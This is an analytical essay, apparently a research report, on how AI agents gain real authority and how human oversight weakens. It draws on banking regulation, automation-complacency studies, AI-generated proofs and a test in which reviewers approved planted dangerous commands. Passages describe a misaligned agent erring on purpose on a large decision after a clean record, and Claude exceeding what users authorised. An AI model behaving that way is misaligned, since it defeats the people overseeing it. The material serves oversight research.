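Suppose the company now learns that the agent has a 5% chance each year of a fault that would cost $5 million, an average loss of $250,000 a year. Going back to human approval might have cost $20,000 while the clerks were still available, and $150,000 once other programs called the agent. With the refund desk closed, it costs $900,000. A manager who looks one year ahead would have paid $150,000 to remove the risk but won't pay $900,000, even though the agent is no safer. (One who looks four years ahead still would.)

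The people who create this cost rarely see it. The accounting team saves a day's work a week by connecting to the agent, but the company doesn't charge the team's budget for what it would later cost to disconnect the agent.

When a developer releases a better model, a company can connect it to the same systems, with the same credentials, that day. The new model then starts with the autonomy that managers granted to its predecessor, so people have much less time to study it before it controls anything important.

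### What agents can reach

Agents seem to be moving from reading to acting. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers package the tools in small programs called servers. For example, one server lets an agent search for concert tickets, and another lets it send cryptocurrency.

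A Claude model sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen human experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with 81% of the labels.

Measured by downloads, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the sixteen months. Among tools from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer rather than just connect to a single service. These tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved the ability to act.

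Permissions are harder to write for tools with many uses. An owner can forbid a tool that transfers cryptocurrency, but a browser tool can fetch either a file the agent needs or malware, as Stein points out. Someone would have to judge each use.

Agents have spread much less across the economy. Servers for software and IT accounted for 90% of downloads, and most action tools support medium-stakes work. In high-stakes occupations, the tools typically handle the less critical parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

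Finance is the main exception. The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold in the same period, so payment tools roughly kept pace with the field, and their growth is less alarming than it first appears.

Downloads are also a loose measure of use. A payment tool installed once counts as one download, whether it is then forgotten or makes ten thousand payments. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Only about a fifth of the servers had download figures, and the early shares rest on little data because monthly downloads started at about 80,000, before growing to 14 million in just over a year. The study also leaves out the private tools that companies build for themselves, where dependence is likely to be deepest.

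The counting method may also exaggerate the rise, because it treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a hundred people install a server with one reading tool, and another hundred install a browser server with twenty action tools and five reading tools, action tools make up 77% of the counted use. A few popular browser servers could therefore account for much of the increase.

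The study is still decent evidence that write access is becoming common, but it provides little evidence about how often people approve what agents do with that access, or whether anyone has come to rely on the agents.

Connecting agents to other software is also getting easier. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their code rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. This should make dependence grow faster, though it could also make the connections easier to rewrite when an owner wants to pull back.

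### Banks and markets

Most financial firms have AI agents but give them little autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises an October survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Firms don't yet regard AI as critical to their business, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*, a German news summary. If so, most firms could still switch their AI off.

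However, banks already use some agents to initiate transactions, move money and make investment decisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, a report on guidance the FCA published in November. This needn't contradict the survey, because an agent can make payments within tight limits without having broad autonomy.

Dependence on outside suppliers is more advanced. They provided 39% of the AI systems in the survey but 53% of those that firms rated as highly material.

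Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave the clearest official warning about trading agents. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in June, Breeden (2026) said that an already exponential increase in AI capability appeared to be accelerating. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports her saying that firms were using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also thought that relying on a person to oversee every action was "unlikely to be realistic". Her view matters because regulators are one of the main reasons banks keep human approval.

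Breeden also warned that many trading agents might react in the same way to the same event, although her most pressing concern was AI's growing skill at finding security flaws. Suppose ten funds each have a 1% chance of dumping their shares on a given day. The chance that all ten sell together is practically zero if they decide independently, but 1% if they all use agents built on one model and the same trigger makes them all sell. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents cause such herding. It is also considering kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market.

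A kill switch is hard to use on AI agents that a market depends on. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that trading agents could threaten liquidity, meaning how easily traders can find someone to deal with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). If agents did most of the buying and selling, switching them off to stop their selling would also remove most of the buyers. Markets can survive a short halt because most trades can wait an hour, but delaying card payments that long would cause trouble. A kill switch for payment agents would therefore need a working substitute for them.

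In September, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said he feared that models that improve themselves could create "a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself", and called for testing to make sure that people can intervene effectively (Ingham, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, 2026). He wants this testing both before and after deployment, and doesn't think regulation is the right place to start (The National, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*, 2026).

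Testing a model can show whether it stops when told to, but not whether a bank can manage without it. The only good test of that is to turn the model off, which outages do by accident. The Bank of England said in November that recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services showed why financial institutions should avoid relying on one provider of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

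A second supplier would keep the service running, but it wouldn't restore human control. If the payments company replaces one refund agent with another, it still has two clerks, and its programs still need an answer within two seconds.

### Public bodies

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows that a large public body can drop an AI supplier if its leaders are determined enough. The department had other vendors, though, so the case is evidence only that it could do without Claude, not AI in general. Switching suppliers may even become easier as common standards spread, while going back to having people do the work keeps getting harder.

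The Bank of England's own use of AI creates a milder dependence. Bailey said AI speeds up the work behind interest-rate decisions but is "not taking a decision", according to KBC's *AI boom could trigger market shocks, Bank of England boss warns*. The committee that sets rates might come to expect more analysis than its staff could produce alone, but its members could still vote if the AI failed on the morning of a meeting. A benefits office that had let an agent approve and pay claims would be much worse off, because the payments would stop.

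### Do audits and contracts hold autonomy back?

There is a good argument that integration restricts AI. A programmer can let an agent run freely on a hobby project without asking anyone, but a bank must satisfy auditors, lawyers and regulators. The FCA's guidance makes senior managers responsible for understanding how much autonomy their systems have and for keeping suitable controls. The FCA also plans to extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. The survey fits this argument, since firms in a heavily regulated industry have widely deployed agents but given hardly any of them broad autonomy. Autonomy may also be limited because adoption is at an early stage, as Breeden's speech suggests.

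Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they also weaken the case for checking its work. In the earlier refund example, each error cost $1,000 and the break-even error rate was 1%. If the company caps refunds at $200, an error costs at most $200 and the break-even rate rises to at least 5%. An agent that errs 3% of the time is then no longer worth reviewing. It has less authority but more autonomy within that authority. This is usually a good trade for safety if the permissions are in fact narrow, which is hard to ensure when the agent has a browser tool.

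Audits and contracts can make it harder to take autonomy back. If the payments company has promised shops a decision on every refund within ten seconds, bringing back human approval would breach the contract. If auditors have approved the automated process, they may also need to approve a manual one.

The checks can also be limited. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% of the surveyed firms relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. Controls on data risks before deployment were also more common than monitoring after deployment, which is when other teams connect their software and managers reassign staff.

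An owner can pay to keep the option of returning decisions from the AI to people. The payments company would need five clerks instead of two to approve every refund, and programs that can tolerate a slow answer. At $60,000 each, the three extra clerks would cost $180,000 a year. They would have little to do in most years, and a rival without them could charge less.

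## When do people defer to a system they cannot check?

Suppose the payments company hires the extra clerks and requires one of them to approve each refund. The agent has read the customer's whole purchase history, while the clerk has thirty seconds and a two-line summary. A clerk with no firm view about a claim will sensibly approve whatever the agent proposes. The clerk can still refuse, but in practice the agent decides who gets paid.

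People defer to a system when they let its judgment settle a question because they believe it is better than their own. A clerk who defers to an AI agent may have thought hard about whether to trust it, so deference is not the same as inattention.

### Formal and real authority

Economists studied this problem in human organisations long before anyone had AI agents. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. (Both terms are about who controls a choice, and not about which actions a system has permission to take.)

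In one model, a boss and a subordinate choose from several projects that look alike until someone studies them, and some would be disastrous. If the boss learns which projects are good, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate learns this, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because choosing blindly could end in disaster. If neither learns it, they do nothing. When the boss learns which projects are good with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate effectively decides in (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases.

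Suppose a company requires a clerk to approve every refund. The clerk can work out the right answer alone for 40% of claims, and an AI agent can for 80%. If the two abilities are independent, the agent effectively decides the 48% of claims that it can work out and the clerk can't. A better model that can work out 95% would decide 57%. If the number of claims also grows until the clerk has time to work out only 10% of them, the agent decides about 86%, even though the clerk must still approve every refund.

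The boss loses little by accepting recommendations from a subordinate who wants roughly what she wants. The model also assumes that his favourite project is always at least somewhat good for her, so accepting it is better than doing nothing. That assumption would be false for an AI system whose objective conflicted badly with its owner's, and an owner who knew about the conflict would do better to refuse its advice.

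Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent decisions among the things that raise a subordinate's real authority, and both are common where people review the work of AI. But one of their reasons for giving up control applies poorly to machines. Real authority encourages employees to show initiative, since few people will study a question carefully if they expect to be overruled. An AI agent that handles refunds will check the next claim just as thoroughly after a clerk has overruled it a hundred times. An owner therefore loses less by overruling an agent than by overruling an employee, which is a modest reason to expect machines to have less real authority than equally well-informed people.

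### When a veto does more harm than good

Suppose a clerk and an AI agent each judge whether refund claims are genuine or fraudulent. The clerk is right 85% of the time and the agent 95%, and their errors are independent. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The agent is right and the clerk wrong in 0.95 × 0.15, or 14.25%, of claims, and the reverse is true in 0.05 × 0.85, or 4.25%. The agent is therefore right in about 77% of disagreements.

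For 10,000 claims and a clerk who is right 85% of the time, the numbers are as follows.

| Agent's accuracy | Disagreements | Agent right | Clerk right | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2,550 | 1,275 | 1,275 | 50% |
| 95% | 1,850 | 1,425 | 425 | 77% |
| 99% | 1,570 | 1,485 | 85 | 95% |

A clerk who overruled the 95%-accurate agent in every disagreement would correct 425 of its 500 mistakes but introduce 1,425 new ones. The company would pay for the clerk and end up with 8,500 correct decisions instead of 9,500.

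Clerks could still help if they knew when to trust themselves. Suppose a clerk feels certain about 2,000 of the claims and is right on 99% of them. If the clerk overrules the agent only on these claims, the company gets about 80 more decisions right than with the agent alone. This is a small gain for a full-time salary, and it disappears when the agent also reaches 99%.

### Where the calculation fails

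The result also holds in some cases where the clerk's and the agent's errors are not independent. If they never erred on the same claim, the agent would be right in 1,500 of their 2,000 disagreements, or 75%. If the agent erred only on claims that the clerk also got wrong, the agent would be right every time they disagreed, and the clerk would never catch any of its mistakes.

Systematic errors matter more, because people can learn where to look for them. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 claims come with a new style of receipt that the agent always misreads, and it makes only 100 mistakes on the other 9,600. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. But the clerk is right in every disagreement over the new receipts, and a veto there would correct 340 decisions. On the remaining claims, the agent is right in about 94% of disagreements. The company should defer to the agent except on the new receipts, but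 it can do so only if someone has noticed the problem.

Unequal stakes can also justify letting a person veto an agent's actions long after the person has become the worse judge, even if most of the vetoes are wrong. Suppose half the claims are fraudulent, and the clerk and agent are each as accurate on fraudulent claims as on genuine ones. When the agent wants to pay and the clerk suspects fraud, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 that the agent is right. But if paying a fraudster costs $1,000 and delaying an honest customer costs $50, the company should still listen to the clerk, because a wrongful payment costs twenty times as much as a wrongful delay. With the 99% accurate agent, the odds rise to about 17.5 to 1, which is still below 20 to 1, so the veto is just worth having.

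The calculation also assumes that the agent and its owner want the same thing. An agent could make 9,999 correct decisions, each worth $10 to its owner, and then make one that serves some other objective and costs $10 million. It would be 99.99% accurate, but deferring to it would have lost the owner about $9.9 million. An honest agent's mistakes might be spread across small and large decisions, while a misaligned agent could err when a decision gave it a chance to pursue its own objective. A good record on small decisions would then be poor evidence about the next large one.

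Finally, someone has to know how accurate the agent is. If the company believes the agent is 95% accurate but it is actually 80% accurate, the clerk would be right in 59% of disagreements, and deferring to the agent would be a mistake.

### The evaluator's problem

Once a system outperforms its judges, they can no longer measure its accuracy by comparing its answers with their own. If the clerk graded the agent this way, the 95% agent would score 81.5%, since the clerk would mark many of its correct answers as wrong. The 99% agent would score 84.3%, less than three points higher, even though it makes a fifth as many mistakes. A perfect agent would score only 85%, while one that copied all the clerk's answers, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

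The company could wait for outcomes instead. If it pays a fraudulent claim, an investigation may expose the fraud a few months later. But a customer whose honest claim the agent refused might give up, and then the company would never learn of the mistake. Outcomes are even less useful for judging advice on a decision such as a merger, where there is only one result, it arrives years later and nobody knows what the alternative would have produced.

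Another option is to test the agent on cases that people can settle, such as a few hundred old claims that investigators spent a week on. This works if the cases nobody can settle are similar enough to these, but that similarity is hard to establish for the cases that matter.

A computer can check a mathematical answer, however hard it was to find. Without that check, research mathematics is very hard to evaluate. When OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February, it acknowledged that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review" (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). By October the company had far more results than experts could review.

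### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written largely by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%.

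Some results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with such proofs at 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. Either way, readers had to trust the model or check the work themselves for most of the results.

Problems emerged less than a day after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. The company withdrew three because of a sign error in one of them, which the other two relied on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It revised fourteen others. The withdrawals were only about 0.4% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate because hardly anyone had read the manuscripts by then. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

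More worryingly, the results build on each other. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions, depends on two other new and unconfirmed results in the release. If each of the three arguments independently had a 90% chance of being right, there would be a 73% chance that all three were right.

Most mathematicians quoted on the release didn't accept the results on OpenAI's word alone. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, thought only seven were relevant and found only one with a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but worries about serious errors among those without Lean proofs (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos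 matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the writing so bad that he would probably have deleted the papers if a stranger had emailed them. He read them anyway, which suggests that reputation still gets a system some attention from people who won't defer to it.

A proper track record would need more information than OpenAI has released. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants it to publish the thousands that the model failed to solve. Knowing how often the model claims a proof that turns out to be wrong would help even more. Experts could estimate this by checking a random sample of fifty unchecked results. If all fifty were correct, the error rate would probably be below 6%. The results that already have Lean proofs are a poor substitute for a random sample, because OpenAI may have found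 the simpler ones easier to formalise.

OpenAI was more careful in August than in October. Its August paper, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, describes staff helping to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. It called the October manuscripts raw research data. A company can check ten results before publication, but with several hundred it is tempting to leave the checking to readers.

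### What a formal proof settles

A Lean proof can nearly remove the need to trust the system that found it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude's help. The proof was about 17 million lines of code, too long for anyone to read, but a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in it.

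Their confidence rests on independent checks rather than on Claude's record. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs, some in different programming languages, checked the proof itself. A mistake would have to get past all of these checks. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that Lean's checker is old-fashioned, literal software that works quite differently from a language model, so the two are unlikely to share a weakness.

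People still need to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For one October result, on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, the paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines, which an expert can read. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that this result is also one of the few that people have worked through themselves. Four days after publication, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements across the whole release matched the original problems.

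A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the paper that comes with it is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, examines OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. At one step, OpenAI's paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the code does solve the problem, mathematicians can trust the theorem but not the written argument, which is the part they would learn from.

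OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists check it. Everyone else can only defer to the model, the company or, eventually, the physicists.

In mathematics, more capable AI may reduce the need for deference. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and in November the company said work on this scale now took 30 hours. The older system of trusting experts was imperfect too. When a startup, Axiom Math, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 minor errors that human referees had missed in 47 published papers.

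Few other decisions can be checked by proof. The payments company could prove that its code never creates money by accident, because engineers can state that condition exactly, but it couldn't prove that a customer deserves a refund. When nobody can write down what a correct answer is, people have to judge the system by its outcomes and by how well it handles easier cases.

### Do people defer when they should?

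The best-known studies suggest that people often defer too little when a machine is better than they are. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The combinations beat people alone but did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person tended to help when people were better at the task and to hurt when the AI was. The combinations showed losses mainly on decision-making tasks and gains on tasks that involved creating something.

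That is roughly what the disagreement calculation predicts for people who overrule too often. But the experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and most tested systems much weaker than today's. Many also gave people unfamiliar tasks and little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. A clerk who uses the same agent for a year would have that chance.

Experts can also misjudge how much to rely on an AI system in their own field. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's predictions. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions didn't improve their average performance. They gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own readings, and they treated the two as separate pieces of evidence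 although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that a hospital would usually do better to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have a radiologist use the AI's prediction.

A follow-up, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), found that people also responded too weakly to an AI's predictions in online fact-checking, more because they overrated their own judgment than because they underrated the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's predictions on those cases added almost nothing.

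These results could lead organisations to give AI agents more autonomy. A manager who finds that an agent does better alone than with a clerk can stop asking the clerk, or train the clerk to defer, which makes the clerk's approval mostly a formality. When employees defer too little, their employer may therefore hand the decision to the agent entirely.

People sometimes rely on algorithms more than on other people, and sometimes less. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes were less likely to bet on it over a human forecaster, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people making numerical estimates relied more on identical advice when they were told it came from an algorithm rather than from people. The effect was weaker when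 they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters gave the advice less weight, which made them less accurate.

The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had just watched a machine fail, while most people in Logg and colleagues' experiments hadn't seen it perform at all. If that explains the difference, people might trust a new agent readily at first, then lose too much trust after its first visible error. As models improve, visible errors become rarer, so they should reduce deference less often. But neither study used a modern AI agent. The programmers in the *SWE-chat* data did use one, and they still pushed back after nearly half of turns. Unlike a clerk with a summary of a refund claim, though, they could run the code and see it fail.

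### Deference without competence

Real authority goes to whoever people believe is better informed, and people can believe this of a system that is wrong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems also kept their advantage when experts used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them.

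Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply and how quickly. When the researchers restricted it to human typing speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. The AI's large supply of relevant facts is a reason for concern about deference, because people would expect the same from someone who knows the subject well. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

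These experiments measured how conversations changed people's opinions, often on political questions, not whether people handed over decisions. A clerk who handles refunds all day may be much harder to sway than a member of the public discussing tax policy. An employer could test this by having the agent recommend the wrong decision on some refund claims with known answers, with explanations as detailed and fluent as usual. If the clerks approved these recommendations nearly as often as correct ones, their approval would be little evidence that the agent was right. They might still be wise to follow it, but only if the company had measured its accuracy some other way.

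## Why does supervision weaken as automation gets more reliable?

People tend to check a machine less carefully once it rarely makes mistakes. A clerk who caught half of the refund agent's errors when it made thirty in every thousand claims may catch a much smaller share when it makes three. The clerk has stopped reading the claims closely, rather than deferring to the agent, and would probably see an error if someone pointed it out.

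Psychologists call it automation complacency when the person supposed to watch an automated system monitors it less. A related problem, automation bias, is following a machine's advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A clerk who approves an AI agent's recommendation of a $900 refund without opening the claim is complacent. If the clerk opens the claim, sees a receipt for $90 and still approves $900 because the agent recommended it, the clerk shows automation bias.

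### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), predates AI agents by decades. It mainly discusses industrial plants where a computer handled normal running and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Designers often saw the operator as unreliable and tried to automate the job. But designers make mistakes too, and they left the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, mostly watching the system and taking over when it failed.

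Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years only watching a screen may control the plant no better than a novice. Operators also tend to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which demands more skill than running it normally.

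Operators need knowledge of the process as well as manual skill. They learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they forget much of what they only hear in a classroom. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. An operator also has to know what the plant is doing when they take over. People who ran plants manually might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over from a computer in a hurry has no time for that.

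Monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites studies which found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators don't effectively monitor a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

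Bainbridge's most serious irony is that the plant uses a computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must still judge whether it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only check whether the results look acceptable, much like the refund clerk with a two-line summary.

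These problems are less severe where stopping the system causes little disruption. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown in such cases, and a programmer can usually stop a coding agent and fix the code the next day. The payments company can't stop its refund agent and wait like this once it has closed the refund desk, and nobody can shut down an aircraft in the air.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly the Airbus A330 by hand while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft lost speed and stalled, and the crew never worked out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

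The crew faced almost exactly the situation Bainbridge had described. They had to fly manually at high altitude, which airline pilots rarely do, with unreliable instruments and no time to work out what the aircraft was doing. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in manual handling at that altitude.

The crash illustrates the problem, but it can't show how often faded skills cause accidents or how many accidents autopilots prevent. The design of the stall warning also contributed. The warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low and restarted when the pilots lowered the nose, so the correct response could have seemed to make things worse.

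There is some evidence of skill loss in medicine. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported that after doctors started using AI to spot precancerous growths in the bowel, they found fewer of them in examinations without it. The researchers compared results from before and after the AI was introduced and did not randomly assign doctors to use it, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

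### Complacency in the laboratory

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored other parts of the system for faults. The routine missed some faults, which the participants had to catch.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in more detail for 24 participants. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The routine always caught 14 of them for some people and nine for others. For a third group, it switched between 14 and nine every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the routine wasn't completely reliable, but also to focus on the two manual tasks.

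People with the inconsistent routine soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with the consistent routine continued to catch a much smaller share. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last twenty minutes, the consistent-routine group improved but still didn't catch up with the other group.

People in the experiment became careless because the automated routine never changed, not because it was reliable. Those whose routine always caught 14 faults did about as well as those whose routine always caught nine. The researchers suspected that complacency would still be a problem if automation were 99% reliable or better, but they had no data on that. An AI agent that makes one mistake in a thousand actions will seem unchanging to almost anyone, so the result probably applies to it, though this extrapolates from a routine that failed every few minutes.

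Complacency also seems to depend on having something else to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected faults very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The sessions lasted only half an hour, so this doesn't contradict the studies Bainbridge cites. Similarly, the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers of automated cars lost awareness of their situation if they took up other tasks. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed evidence on partly automated driving, where the driver must keep watching the road.

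If competing tasks are the main cause, a programmer who approves commands while answering email is in the worst position. Someone who only reviews might do much better, but the employer would have to pay for their whole day.

### Does it happen to professionals?

The evidence that more automation makes failures worse comes largely from studies of students. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that as the degree of automation rose, people and machines together did better in routine operation, but people did worse when they had to take over after the automation failed. This decline seemed to appear mostly when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. For the payments company's coding model, that would be the step from explaining a bug to proposing the fix.

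In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the pattern holds in complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning compared these four with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator with four levels of automation. Routine performance improved with more automation in one of the five experiments, worsened in another and showed no clear difference in three. The nuclear operators' awareness of what the plant was doing rose with automation, although the meta-analysis suggests it should fall.

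That seriously challenges any general law, but it leaves open the most important question, which is how well people do the main task after they have to take it back. Only one of the five experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured this. It found no effect, but a single null result is weak evidence about rare emergencies. The comparison includes no such measure for the nuclear experiment. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails, and argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can answer some of the doubts about its use in design.

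Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pattern may hold for simple work. Approving an agent's commands is probably closer to the students' tasks than to running a reactor, because it is quick and repetitive, people often do it alone, and most of them have had no training for it.

### The planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test so far of how well people review an agent's actions. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

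Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated check that reviews actions in place of the user blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

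The setting probably made people look less careful than they are. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. A programmer with access to a live customer database has more reason to read each command. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

Even so, the automated check would still be ahead if people caught six times as many dangerous commands in real work as they did in the study. The study's setting therefore casts more doubt on the 13.6% figure than on the comparison. A stronger objection is that the commands were clearly dangerous, which may favour an automated check. Whether deleting a folder is a disaster often depends on what the user wanted, which the user knows best. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real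 actions in which Claude had exceeded what someone had authorised. Anthropic called switching to the check "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. The decline looks like fatigue and fits the older work on vigilance, but the testers who had got through 50 prompts when the command appeared may have been clicking quickly from the start.

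### Ninety-seven per cent approval

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier article. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of the commands were harmless and users refused all the others, they would be reviewing perfectly. The planted commands are much better evidence, because users should have refused every one of them.

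Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people review plans more carefully than single commands. That seems right, but people also have more to disagree with in a plan. A programmer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library and still overlook a step that would delete customer records. Nobody has published a test of whether users catch dangerous plans.

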